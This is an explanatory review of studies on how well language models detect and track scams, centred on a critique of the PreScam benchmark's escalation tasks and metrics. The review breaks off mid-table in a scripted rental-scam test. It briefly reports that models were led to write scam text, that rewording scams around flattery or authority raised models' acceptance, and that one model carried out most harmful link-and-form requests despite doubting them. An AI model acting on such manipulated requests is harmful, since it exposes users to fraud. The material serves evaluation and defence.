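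Some of the missed scams may have been impossible to detect, since a "wrong number" text may contain no cue until the recipient answers. The false positive rates are difficult to apply to real messages because Lu and Butler used ordinary conversations about set topics as their honest examples, and few of those would resemble a bank alert or a rental offer.

### Knowing what counts as an impostor scam

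In an impostor scam, the scammer poses as someone the victim already trusts, such as a bank or a relative. Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026), in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, asked five models to find such scams among 1,357 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 187 of which the researchers had identified as impostor scams. Each model judged all the complaints without a definition, and then again with each of six definitions published by consumer protection bodies. They reasoned that a model that already knows what an impostor scam is won't change its answers much when it reads a definition.

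They measured the change with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. To pass, a model needed a kappa of at least 0.85 with all six definitions. GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, while GPT 5.2, GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed.

The models that passed were no better at catching scams. Without a definition, GPT 5.5 had a recall of 0.90 and GPT 5.2 had a recall of 0.96. But GPT 5.5's precision was 0.82 and GPT 5.2's was 0.52, which means roughly 37 false positives for GPT 5.5 and 166 for GPT 5.2. Giving GPT 5.2 the Bureau's definition raised its precision to 0.92 but lowered its recall to 0.75. So at least part of GPT 5.2's problem was its threshold for calling something a scam, which a few sentences of instruction changed.

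Passing the test shows that a model's answers are stable, but stable answers can still be wrong. In this test, the two stable models were also the most precise. All five models failed a similar test on identity theft, but Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the published descriptions of identity theft are less clear and less consistent.

This is also an easier setting than Lena's. The complaints came from people who already suspected a problem and often knew how it had ended. The researchers drew them from categories about fraud, so the models mostly had to tell one kind of fraud from another, rather than fraud from honest business.

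### Naming the persuasion technique

A model may recognise a scam without being able to say how it works on the victim. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PsyScam*, tested this with 1,126 reports from public scam-reporting sites, using nine labels:

- authority and impersonation
- phantom riches, such as a prize or a guaranteed return
- fear and intimidation
- liking
- urgency and scarcity
- pretext and trust, where an invented story makes the scammer credible
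- reciprocity
- consistency, where small requests lead to larger ones
- social proof, or pointing to what other people do

An LLM proposed labels and supporting quotations for each report, and human annotators checked them. A report can have several labels. RoBERTa, a supervised encoder, reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.53 for Qwen3-30B, which had no training on the task. GPT-4.1-mini's precision of 0.83 was about as good as RoBERTa's, but its recall was lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.90. The techniques it named were usually present, but it missed others. The prompt's instruction to name a technique only when fairly sure may partly explain this.

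A much simpler classifier that uses only word frequencies scored 0.86, almost as high as the best system on this test. A high score is therefore little evidence that a system understands why the technique works.

Ma and colleagues also had eight LLMs write scam text. In the completion task, a model received the first 20%, 40% or 60% of a real scam message and the list of techniques in the original, and wrote the rest. Only 25% to 34% of the results contained exactly the original set of techniques, according to an LLM that labelled them. Showing more of the message made almost no difference. In the augmentation task, the models rewrote a complete message to add one technique, and succeeded in 65% to 88% of cases. The success rate was lower for completion partly because it required 3.5 techniques on average instead of one.

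The researchers compared the generated texts with the originals using ROUGE and BLEU, which count shared words and phrases. Completions scored very low, with BLEU at about 0.02, but Ma and colleagues read them and found that many conveyed the right techniques in different words, which these measures miss. The augmentation results also show that word overlap is a poor measure of quality. Qwen3-30B had the highest overlap of the eight models and the lowest success rate, as one would expect from a model that often left the message nearly unchanged.

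### What gives a finished conversation away

A finished transcript usually includes the demand for money, which gives the scam away. In *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four safety classifiers, which are LLMs already trained to judge whether text is harmful, and tested them on four collections of synthetic conversations. Each cell in the table shows the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate (the share of scams that the classifier missed), both as percentages.

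| Collection | LlamaGuard | LlamaGuard 2 | LlamaGuard 3 | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASC | 73.0 / 23.8 | 72.7 / 0.0 | 33.7 / 5.7 | 20.4 / 14.5 |
| SASC | 95.3 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 0.2 | 66.4 / 5.6 | 31.5 / 2.9 |
| SSC | 70.0 / 15.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| SSD | 93.3 / 0.0 | 69.7 / 0.2 | 58.5 / 6.4 | 19.8 / 4.5 |

LlamaGuard missed no scams in two of the collections, but it also flagged nearly every honest conversation in them. Its F1 there was 0.66. When half the conversations are scams, flagging every conversation gives an F1 of 0.67. MD-Judge had the best balance on three collections but still flagged between a fifth and a third of the honest conversations in them.

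A small recurrent network, which reads text in order and has none of an LLM's broad training, did far better, with an F1 of at least 0.998 on every collection. This is probably due more to how easy the conversations are to tell apart than to the network's ability. In SSD, for example, the scams concern subjects such as refunds, technical support and social security numbers, while the honest calls include deliveries and insurance, so a classifier can get many of them right by recognising the subject.

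A model can even identify many scams from the length of the call alone. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, turned what appears to be the same collection into speech. With three training runs combined, a predictor given only the length of each call reached an AUC of 0.86. Single runs were unstable. The reported average and spread fit two runs near 0.86 and one near 0.15, which would have learned the relation backwards. Their own system, which uses the audio, reached an AUC of 0.95 after ten seconds. Few scammers ask for money that early, so the request for money can't be the only clue.

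Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed many of these shortcuts in *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* by generating Chinese phone calls in groups. In each group, a fraudulent call and its lawful counterparts have the same participants, opening and early talk of risk. They differ only once the caller does something that settles whether the call is fraudulent, such as asking for a credential or allowing the other person to verify the claim through official channels. Harris's messages and Lena's phone call make a similar pair.

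Three text classifiers perfectly separated the fraudulent calls from both unrelated calls and ordinary service calls. Against the lawful siblings, their macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 1.00 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The size of the drop depends on what the classifier has seen in training. In a separate check, F1 was 0.88 on familiar scenarios and 0.61 on families that the researchers had held out of training.

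LLMs had the same difficulty. Each test set had 600 fraudulent calls and 300 lawful ones, so a system that labelled every call as fraud would be 66.7% accurate. No system in the main results did better, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.7-Max reached that level by labelling all or nearly all the calls as fraud. Liu and colleagues conclude that many systems react to risky vocabulary and miss the action that determines whether a call is fraudulent. Human experts agreed with the corrected labels on about 79% of a sample, so the task is hard but feasible.

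A missing ability may not explain all of these errors. The text-only LLMs worked from automatic transcripts whose accuracy the researchers did not measure, and a transcription error could hide the decisive action. Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-5.2 also identified almost no fraud in the June test set, then labelled every call in the July set as fraud. Their ability to recognise fraud is unlikely to have changed that much between two sets built in the same way. The problem also doesn't affect every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in nearly all the scams but raised only one false alarm in Xu and colleagues' 60 legitimate rental conversations that looked suspicious, compared with twelve for GPT-4o.

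### Rewording the scam

Researchers can also test for reliance on cues by keeping the fraud the same and changing its presentation. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) wrote 37 scenarios, such as an offer of concert tickets from a stranger, and asked models whether they would accept. They then had GPT-4 rewrite each scenario around one persuasion technique. GPT-4 accepted 9% of the original offers. Rewriting the offers around liking raised this to 26%, and authority raised it to 23%, but scarcity left it at 9%. These percentages represent only about three to nine scenarios, and the models are now old. Still, the pattern makes sense if a model treats a deadline as a warning sign and a friendly manner as reassurance, in which case Harris's compliments would help him more than his deadline.

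*Scam Shield* (2025) tested models on scams that its researchers had reworded to sound legitimate. Even with examples in the prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 78% of the cases, Claude 3 Haiku on 70% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 59%. After fine-tuning, the same Llama reached 87%, about as high as on two collections of ordinary scams. Small models can evidently learn to handle this kind of rewording, although romance scams that relied on emotional language remained difficult.

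Scammers who write with an LLM may get some of this disguise without trying. *SoK* (2025), a review of LLM-generated phishing, reports that combinations of persuasion cues separate phishing from honest text less well when an LLM wrote the text. Some detectors missed more of the phishing whose persuasion patterns resembled those of honest text, while others caught more of it.

Making a scam more obvious doesn't guarantee a safe response. In a test reported in *Beyond Belief* (2026), researchers added cues such as misspellings and suspicious activity warnings to false messages. Llama-3.1-8B's average credibility rating fell from 2.97 to 1.68 on a seven-point scale, but the model still carried out 72% of the harmful requests. In these tests the user typically asked for the action directly, for example by telling the model to open a link and submit a form, and the model may have given that instruction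 more weight than its own low rating.

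## PreScam: predicting how reported scams progress

Most of the tests above let a model read the whole message or call. For their benchmark, *PreScam*, Sun and colleagues instead cut each scam off partway and asked models what would happen next. In one task, a model estimates whether the scam is about to enter its final stage, and in the other it lists what the scammer will still do. The claim that LLMs struggle to track escalation rests on the results of these two tasks, so it depends heavily on how Sun and colleagues built the data and scored the answers.

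### From complaints to conversations

The data come from Scam Tracker, a public website run by the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American network of organisations that handle complaints about businesses. Both consumers and businesses submit reports, according to the BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026). Sun and colleagues started with 177,989 reports from February 2024 to November 2025. Many contain little information about any conversation. For example, one report filed under identity theft with a loss of $4,500 consists of the sentence "I was not paid for the work that I done."

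Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to select 25,402 reports that contained a chat log or described several exchanges. They then dropped those with fewer than two rounds of engagement, which left 13,007, and removed malformed entries, which left 11,573, or 6.5% of the original reports. These cover 20 categories, but employment scams make up 31.6% of them.

Another LLM, MiniMax-2.5, rewrote each report as a "scam kill chain", named after the security term for the steps of an attack. Each chain has three stages. *Initial contact* briefly summarizes how the scammer reached the victim. *Engagement* is a series of rounds, each with an action by the scammer, the victim's response if the report gives one, and at least one of nine persuasion techniques. The techniques are those from *PsyScam*, except that "evoking social norms" replaces reciprocity. *Termination* briefly summarizes how the scam ended.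 MiniMax then checked its output against a list of common mistakes. The finished conversations have 3.87 rounds on average, and most have between three and five.

If Lena had paid Harris and reported it, her complaint might have come out like this:

| Stage | Summary | Technique | Does the final stage come next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial contact | A man who claims to own the apartment replies to Lena | | |
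| Round 1 | He says he is abroad and sends a lockbox code | Pretext and trust | No |
| Round 2 | He compliments her and asks for documents, which she sends | Liking | No |
| Round 3 | He says two other people want the apartment, and she accepts | Urgency and scarcity | No |
| Round 4 | He sends a lease, then asks for $1,800 to hold the apartment | Consistency | Yes |
| Termination | Lena pays and he stops replying | | |

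The lease no longer has its own round. Sun and colleagues instructed MiniMax to merge or move any action that didn't clearly use a persuasion technique, so messages without a clear technique tend to be absorbed into neighbouring ones. These messages show the difference between tracking and cue recognition most clearly, so a benchmark that removes them is less able to distinguish the two abilities.

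The models being tested didn't see the original messages either. They received a summary of the initial contact, followed by the scammer's and victim's actions in each round, apparently in MiniMax's one- or two-sentence summaries. MiniMax wrote those summaries from the whole report, which was filed by someone who already suspected fraud. The first line of a prefix can therefore identify Harris as a scammer, which Lena couldn't have known at the time.

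Much of the conversation is also missing from the reports. Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work* describes a UC San Diego project in which LLM-driven personas, with human oversight, talked to 568 scammer accounts. The average conversation lasted 7.8 days, almost half had more than 26 messages, and the longest had 487. PreScam's rounds are more like the episodes that a victim remembered and thought worth mentioning. Some reports include chat logs, but the average of 3.87 rounds suggests that most conversations were heavily condensed.

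Sun and colleagues had three PhD-level reviewers check MiniMax's work. The reviewers scored 200 kill chains before and after the self-review, without knowing which version was which. The average rose from 7.10 to 7.37 out of 8. The choice of techniques was the weakest part, averaging about 1.6 out of 2 after the self-review, while the division into rounds scored close to 2. So the kill chains are mostly faithful to the reports, though the reviewers couldn't check the reports against what had happened. None of the four criteria specifically covered where the final stage begins, which the first task depends on.

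### Is the scam about to end?

For a prefix that ends with round t, the correct label y<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the scammer's next move enters the termination stage and 0 if it doesn't. The system returns a score r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1. If r<sup>+</sup> and r<sup>−</sup> are the scores of randomly chosen prefixes labelled 1 and 0, then

AUC = P(r<sup>+</sup> > r<sup>−</sup>) + ½ P(r<sup>+</sup> = r<sup>−</sup>)

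For alert time, the alarm threshold is the score that 10% of the prefixes labelled 0 reach. If the first alarm comes after round a and the final stage would be round T, then

alert time = T − a

Sun and colleagues trained eight systems on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%, about 2,300 conversations. The four LLMs had no training on the task. Each received the conversation so far and returned a single number, its estimate of the probability that the next move would enter the termination stage.

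| System | AUC (%) | AUPR (%) | Alert time (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round number only | 77.6 | 53.3 | 1.76 |
| Word weights (TF-IDF), logistic regression | 81.1 | 61.6 | 1.58 |
| Word weights (TF-IDF), neural network | 79.6 | 59.0 | 1.60 |
| Averaged word vectors, neural network | 81.6 | 61.9 | 1.57 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 79.5 | 56.5 | 1.73 |
| Hierarchical encoder | 79.5 | 60.2 | 1.60 |
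| Transformer trained from scratch | 79.6 | 56.7 | 1.71 |
| BERT | 83.4 | 65.6 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 44.9 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.9 | 47.3 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.7 | 45.2 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.3 | 41.9 | 2.03 |

All four LLMs ranked the prefixes much better than guessing but worse than the position-only baseline. Guessing would give an AUC of 50% and an AUPR of roughly 25%, since each conversation has one prefix labelled 1 and about three labelled 0.

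The baseline may have learned how long these conversations usually are when the LLMs had not, but this explains less of its higher AUC than it seems to. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, and logistic regression on a single number can only preserve or reverse the order of that number. So the baseline only needed to learn that later rounds are more likely to be the last. An LLM that returned 0.1 after round 1, 0.2 after round 2 and so on would also have scored 77.6%.

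Still, it wouldn't be sensible for an LLM to answer like that. If it predicts that a scam will run to dozens of messages, as many real ones do, then round 4 is hardly closer to the end than round 3, and its score will depend mostly on what the conversation is about. This lowers its AUC when prefixes from different conversations are ranked together, as they appear to be here. Suppose a model scores the three rounds of one scam 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the three rounds of another 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It has put the rounds of each scam in the right order. But the final prefix of the second scam ranks below both earlier prefixes of the first, so only six of the eight pairs are right. The AUC is therefore 75%, whereas ranking by round number alone would give 100%.

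A model could therefore follow each scam correctly and still score below the baseline. It isn't clear from the published averages whether this happened. One could check by comparing prefixes only within the same conversation, although the round number would get a perfect score there because the last prefix always has the highest number.

The trained systems have a further advantage because different kinds of scam take different numbers of rounds in PreScam. They can learn from the text to recognise a job scam, for example, and expect it to end when job scams usually do. Neither the position-only baseline nor the LLMs had information about how long each kind of scam usually lasts in PreScam.

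Sun and colleagues see the trained systems' lead as a sign that good risk estimates require learning "sequential risk signals" from data. The results don't support the "sequential" part very well. The second-best system averages the vectors of all the words so far, so its estimate doesn't depend on whether the request for documents came before or after the compliment. The third-best uses the weights of words and word pairs. Both had a higher AUC than the LSTM, the hierarchical encoder and the transformer trained from scratch, all of which are designed to use order. BERT also uses order, but it was pretrained on a great deal of other text before Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it, which may be why it came first. The hierarchical encoder also builds on a pretrained model, but that model stayed frozen and encoded each round separately. The order-aware systems might have done better with more tuning,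 but in these results most of the trained systems' improvement over the round number seems to come from which words have appeared so far, such as words about payment.

### Early warnings as false alarms

The systems rank very differently by alert time than by AUC. Grok 4.1 Fast has the worst AUC but the longest alert time, at 2.03 turns. BERT has the best AUC, but its alert time is only 1.50 turns, shorter than the 1.76 obtained using the round number. Sun and colleagues suggest that some LLMs are more likely to warn early even though their overall risk estimates are poor.

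This may be giving Grok too much credit. Every prefix except the last is labelled 0, so an alarm two turns before the end counts as a false alarm. A system that raised its alarm at exactly the right prefix every time would have an alert time of 1, the shortest possible for a system that warns before the end at all. Anything longer has to come from prefixes on which, according to the labels, the system should have stayed silent. A long alert time could mean that a system sensed the danger early, or that its mistakes happened to fall in early rounds. (Bad ranking doesn't guarantee a long alert time, though. Qwen3-235B has the shortest of all, with an AUC of 68.7%.)

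The averages probably also leave out conversations in which a system never raised an alarm. The round-number baseline can keep its false alarms to 10% only by raising no alarms in the first three rounds, so it never raises one in a three-round scam. If those scams counted as zero, its average should be below 1 rather than 1.76. If such conversations are left out, missing a scam entirely doesn't count against a system's alert time.

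An alarm after round 2 would be the most useful for Lena, since it would come before she gives up her old room. It counts as an error under the labels, because two more rounds are still to come. Early alarms like this lower a system's AUC and AUPR but improve its alert time, so it's not surprising that the metrics give different results.

### What counts as the end

The word "termination" suggests the moment when the scammer strikes, and Sun and colleagues describe the task as warning before the interaction escalates to that point. In their instructions to MiniMax, however, they defined the final field, "outcome", more broadly, as a summary of how things turned out. Their examples were a victim who sees through the fraud, a victim who loses money, and a scammer who vanishes.

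These are very different events. The danger has peaked if Lena pays, but it has mostly passed if she calls the management company and learns that Harris is a fraud. The prefix just before her discovery is still labelled 1, so a model that lowered its estimate of risk in response to her growing suspicion would lose points. The demand for money is often a persuasive act too, because it comes with a deadline or a pretext, so it can easily end up in the last round of engagement, as it does in the table above. In such cases the right answer is "yes" only once the demand has been made, and a system that flags it can at best warn Lena between the request and the payment.

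Failed scams may well be common in PreScam. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger selection from the same 177,989 reports. Relationship scams had the highest share of reports with a financial loss, at just under half. PreScam's share could be higher, because people probably lose money more often when a scam lasts several rounds. Each PreScam conversation has a label for whether the scammer succeeded, so researchers could score successful and failed endings separately.

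The LLMs may also have answered a slightly different question. They had to estimate the chance that the final stage came next, but they returned the answer in a field called "risk_score". Someone asked how risky Lena's conversation is could reasonably answer "very" from round 1 onwards. The study's second task suggests that at least one model rated the conversations this way. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each prefix already looked like a scam, then trained a classifier on its answers. The classifier's reported precision and recall imply that GPT-4o-mini answered yes for about 85% of prefixes. If a model rates nearly every prefix as risky, its risk scores will be high throughout and won't help much in predicting which round comes last.

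Even so, the question was about the next move, and BERT's results show that the text contains usable information about when the end is near. A model that understood the question and had a good sense of how scams unfold should have been able to use some of that information. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that fails to follow the scam from one that follows it but interprets "termination" differently.

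The study lacks several useful comparisons. Sun and colleagues gave the LLMs no examples of the task and didn't fine-tune any of them. They didn't test people on the task either, so nobody knows whether an AUC of 70% is poor by human standards. The data include no legitimate conversations, so a system never has to decide whether there is a scam at all, or lower its estimate because a worry turned out to be unfounded. The paper calls these four models frontier LLMs, but the strongest models in the study, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested only on the second task. There don't seem to be any published results for newer models on the first.

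### What will the scammer do next?

The second task begins only once the classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's judgements labels a prefix as clearly a scam. The LLM then predicts the scammer's remaining actions. In the Unlimited setting, it may list any number of actions. In the Limited setting, Sun and colleagues tell it how many actions remain and ask it to list that many.

They score the predictions with two hit rates. For conversation i, let A<sub>i</sub> be the set of things the scammer really went on to do and Â<sub>i</sub> the set that the model predicted. Let P<sub>i</sub> and P̂<sub>i</sub> be the corresponding sets of persuasion techniques. Over N conversations,

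action hit rate = (1/N) Σ |A<sub>i</sub> ∩ Â<sub>i</sub>| / |A<sub>i</sub>|

technique hit rate = (1/N) Σ |P<sub>i</sub> ∩ P̂<sub>i</sub>| / |P<sub>i</sub>|

Both are forms of recall. Sun and colleagues also report precision, the share of predicted actions that match something real. They use GPT-4o-mini to identify matches, counting any prediction that describes the same tactic, demand or behaviour, even if the details differ. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a human reviewer on 92% of 199 actions from 100 conversations. This is good agreement, though GPT-4o-mini is also one of the models being tested.

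Each cell below gives the Unlimited result, then the Limited one. ROUGE-L measures how many words the prediction shares with the real text in the same order.

| Model | Action hits (%) | Technique hits (%) | Precision (%) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 71.8 → 57.5 | 58.2 → 50.9 | 73.2 → 66.7 | 0.151 → 0.187 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 → 40.5 | 57.6 → 45.6 | 71.7 → 59.6 | 0.145 → 0.208 |
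| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4 → 63.9 | 53.8 → 43.2 | 70.5 → 73.5 | 0.134 → 0.190 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 → 63.6 | 60.4 → 49.7 | 53.8 → 71.2 | 0.113 → 0.159 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.8 → 52.5 | 55.6 → 46.4 | 67.3 → 69.2 | 0.138 → 0.198 |

Every hit rate fell when the models were told how many actions remained, even though this gave them extra information. The most likely reason is that they wrote shorter lists. Suppose that after round 2 Harris mentions other interested tenants and asks for a deposit. A model that predicts six common moves of rental scammers, including these two, has an action hit rate of 100%. If it may name only two and picks the deposit and a fee for the keys, its hit rate drops to 50%, although it has the same information about Harris. DeepSeek-V3.2 fits this pattern well, because its precision rose from 53.8% without the limit to 71.2% with it. However, list length can't fully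 explain the results, because GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4o-mini also became less precise under the limit.

Text similarity rose for much the same reason that hit rates fell. ROUGE-L usually combines precision and recall, so extra words lower it even if they describe things that really happened. For example, the real action might be "asks for a deposit by bank transfer". One model predicts three actions of seven words each, including an exact match. Its 21 words contain all seven reference words, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.50 and an action hit. Another model predicts only "asks for a statement from her bank". This shares four of seven words in order, which gives 0.57, but Harris never asks for a bank statement, so the hit rate is zero.

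Sun and colleagues conclude from such differences that the main difficulty is recovering the structure of the scam rather than producing similar text. They summarise the results of both tasks as a gap between the models' surface fluency and their ability to model how a scam progresses. The models are probably fluent, given what other studies have found, but neither PreScam task measures fluency. The ROUGE-L scores are low in both settings, and word overlap is a poor measure of whether a text is grammatical or convincing.

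The abstract describes the task as predicting the next action, but the judge matches predictions to real actions in any order, so the hit rates also measure progression less well than this suggests. A model that predicts Harris will ask for the deposit and then flatter Lena gets full credit even if he does the two in reverse. Much of the score may come from predicting what rental scammers generally do, which requires only recognising the type of scam.

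The first task has the round number as a baseline, and comparing against it changed the meaning of the results. The second task has no comparable baseline, so it is hard to say whether 79.4% is impressive or 40.5% is bad. A simple baseline would make the same predictions for every conversation, for example that the scammer will ask for money, ask for personal details, set a deadline and invent a new fee. For techniques, it would always name the most common ones. This might work rather well, since Ma, Yanai and colleagues found that building credibility plays a part in nearly every kind of scam.

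The action hit rate is higher than the technique hit rate in nine of the ten combinations of model and setting, the exception being GPT-4o-mini in the Limited setting. This counts against Sun and colleagues' suggestion that models often grasp the broad manipulative intent before they get the concrete step right. They cite a case that fits their view, in which GPT-4o-mini had close to the best technique hit rate (44.9%) and the lowest action hit rate (28.4%) on technical support scams in the Limited setting, but this is weak evidence because it covers only one model and one type of scam. The opposite conclusion, that models grasp concrete steps before intent, would be just as weakly supported, because matching an action is a lenient judgement about meaning, while matching a technique requires choosing the same one of nine labels. Labelling techniques was also the weakest part of MiniMax's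 work in the human review.

### Would other LLMs or more training close the gap?

The trained encoders' lead is consistent with results on other classification tasks. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reviews earlier work in which encoders trained on enough labelled data tend to beat larger LLMs that have not been trained on the task. PreScam has plenty of labelled data, with roughly 36,000 prefixes in its training set.

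The size of the advantage seems to depend on the labels. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most zero-shot LLMs matched or beat a trained BERT-like model at recognising whether a text was positive or negative. The BERT-like models beat most LLMs at sorting texts by genre and topic, where the right answer depends on specific guidelines. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), more specifically worded labels also helped zero-shot models classify how Reddit users respond to misinformation, when the labels suited the topic. Like the genre and topic labels, "termination" is defined by guidelines, in this case the instructions that MiniMax followed, and the encoders could learn its meaning from examples.

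The follow-up study by Ma, Yanai and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, with a newer model and a few examples in the prompt. It used 1,115 conversations in which a bank employee asks a customer about a suspicious payment. A security company generated these conversations from real investigations to protect customers' privacy, although the abstract describes them as real. After every turn, a system had to label which of 18 scam scenarios the customer was describing, or choose "legitimate" if no evidence of a scam had come up yet. The scenarios belong to six broader groups called tactics. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

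| System | Tactic F1 (%) | Scenario F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no examples | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five examples | 62.1 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 64.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4, five examples | 70.9 | 45.8 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 81.3 | 66.2 |
| Their own system, built on the encoder ELECTRA | 84.1 | 71.4 |

Five examples helped Llama a great deal and GPT-5.4 somewhat, but neither matched the trained encoders. This is some evidence that a better model and a better prompt wouldn't close the gap in PreScam. But five examples can illustrate at most five of the 19 possible labels, so the LLMs still had to guess where Ma, Yanai and colleagues set the boundaries between many of them.

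The gap between LLMs and trained classifiers was similar when the models didn't have to track anything. On complete written reports, an LLM identified the right scenario 67.5% of the time and a trained classifier 82.7%, a difference of about 15 points. On the unfolding conversations, GPT-5.4 with examples was right on 54.2% of turns and RoBERTa on 71.4%, a difference of about 17 points. The LLM in the first comparison may not have been GPT-5.4, so the two differences aren't strictly comparable. Even so, most of the encoders' advantage here seems to come from familiarity with the labels. The task also differs from Lena's problem, since the customer has already paid and is describing what happened.

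Fine-tuning an LLM would give it the same familiarity, and fine-tuned LLMs have beaten encoders at forecasting personal attacks in online discussions. In *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small LLMs to rate risk from 0 to 10 after every turn. They trained the models on 600 synthetic dialogues, made up of matched pairs of scams and legitimate conversations, and tested them on 40. Llama-3.2-1B was off by 1.56 points on average. Phi-4-mini was off by 2.06, mostly because it rated low-risk conversations too high. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was off by 5.58, which is worse than always answering 5, because that answer is never off by more than 5 points. Qwen3-1.7B often continued the conversation instead of rating it.

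So training doesn't reliably make a small LLM a good judge of risk, although some of these failures have more to do with the format of the answer than with the danger. There was again no position-only baseline, so an average error of 1.56 could come from following the conversation or from learning that scores in these dialogues tend to rise. The reference scores also came from another LLM.

When scams are mixed with ordinary life, the gap between a trained model and a strong untrained one can be quite small. In *ORACLE*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) hid the steps of scams that victims had reported in records of everyday phone use. The histories covered 15 days on average, and a system saw ten events at a time. Their trained system, a 4-billion-parameter model with a memory of earlier contacts, gave its first alert 44.5% of the way through a scam on average, compared with 50.7% for GPT-5.1,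 with missed scams counting as the maximum. GPT-5.1 caught more of the scams overall and had a slightly lower false alert rate, 13.9% against 14.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same small model detected scams late and gave many false alerts, so its success depended on a more elaborate method, in which a larger model that knew how each scam ended guided the training.

The strongest evidence that untrained LLMs can warn early comes from *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*. The paper's system splits the work among several prompts to an open-weight DeepSeek model. One prompt keeps a running summary of the conversation, including who the other person claims to be, and updates it more often as the threat grows. The system flagged all 83 real romance scams in a public collection. The median conversation had 469 turns, and the median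 first alarm came at turn 6.

An alarm at turn 6 of 469 would be very valuable to a victim, but raising it isn't really tracking risk over time. By then the scammer has usually done little more than introduce himself, perhaps as a military officer or an oil-rig engineer, and the system has probably recognised a familiar persona. Nearly all of these alarms would count as errors in PreScam's first task, because the end of the conversation was still hundreds of turns away.

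Early alarms are only useful if honest conversations don't set them off. The 83 romance scams had no legitimate conversations to compare them with, but the same system was also tested on 128 scams and 150 legitimate conversations of various kinds. It flagged 126 of the scams and four of the legitimate conversations, a false alarm rate of 2.7%. However, only 15 of the legitimate conversations were written to resemble scams, and the other 135 came from general collections of dialogue. The legitimate conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. The system first checks a conversation after three messages and then every few messages, so it has only two or three chances to raise a false alarm in eight messages, but many more in the hundreds that two people who really are getting to know each other might exchange.

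PreScam can't test whether a model can tell scams from honest conversations, since every conversation in it is a scam. In the training data for *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a model sees part of a phone call and must first say whether it is a scam. It predicts the caller's next words only if the answer is yes. A model that expects a demand for money in every call would get the honest calls wrong.

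## Scripted scam conversations read turn by turn

PreScam relies on victims' reports, but researchers can also write scam conversations themselves. They then know which message gives the fraud away, because they put it there, and they can write an honest version of the same story. The drawback is that these conversations never took place and contain only the tricks the researchers thought of.

The housing study that Xu and colleagues published in August 2026 is the most controlled of these tests. Its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rarely missed a scam or raised a false alarm. But the other four models did much worse, and Claude raised far more false alarms when the conversations were about jobs instead of apartments.

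### Four places where trust can fail

Xu and colleagues wrote 20 rental scenarios, which they call families. Each family has one honest version and four fraudulent ones, one for each link in the chain of trust. They worded each version in three ways: with obvious warning signs such as a deadline, in neutral language, and in polished administrative language. This gives 20 × 5 × 3 = 300 conversations, of which 240 are scams. A program assembled the text from a fixed plan, so every model read the same messages.

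In one family, a contact called Maya Chen handles an application for a unit at Willow Hall:

| Broken link | What is wrong | Willow Hall example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The contact isn't who she claims to be, or doesn't represent the company | Chen writes from an address that nothing connects to the authorised leasing staff |
| Asset control | The contact is genuine but has no control over this apartment | Chen works for the organisation, but its records assign the unit to another team |
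| Verification | Nothing is proven false, but the evidence doesn't justify the next step | Chen says the application has final approval, but the record shows only a preliminary review |
| Transaction path | Everything is genuine except where the money or documents go | Chen sends the renter to a payment site that isn't the registered one |

Only one link may be broken in each scam. Lena's case wouldn't qualify, because several of her links could be broken at once.

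The model reads up to five prefixes of each conversation, each ending with a message from the contact. It also sees its own earlier answers and the official records that apply to the case. After each prefix, it answers "continue", "verify", "warn" or "stop", and names the broken link or says there is none. Any answer except "continue" counts as an intervention. Xu and colleagues call naming the right link *trust-chain localisation*.

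In both the honest version of the Willow Hall story and the version where verification fails, Chen says that final approval has been issued, so a model has to compare her claim with the record to tell the two apart. But because the test supplies the records, the model doesn't have to do some of the hardest work. Lena had to think of looking up the tax records and find the management company's number herself.

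### Warning and diagnosing

In the table below, a first diagnosis is correct if the model names the right link the first time it intervenes. If the model never intervenes in a scam, that scam counts as a failure.

| Model | Intervened in scams (%) | Correct first diagnosis, all scams (%) | Correct when it intervened (%) | False alarms in honest conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
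| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 | 11.7 | 48.3 | 31.7 |
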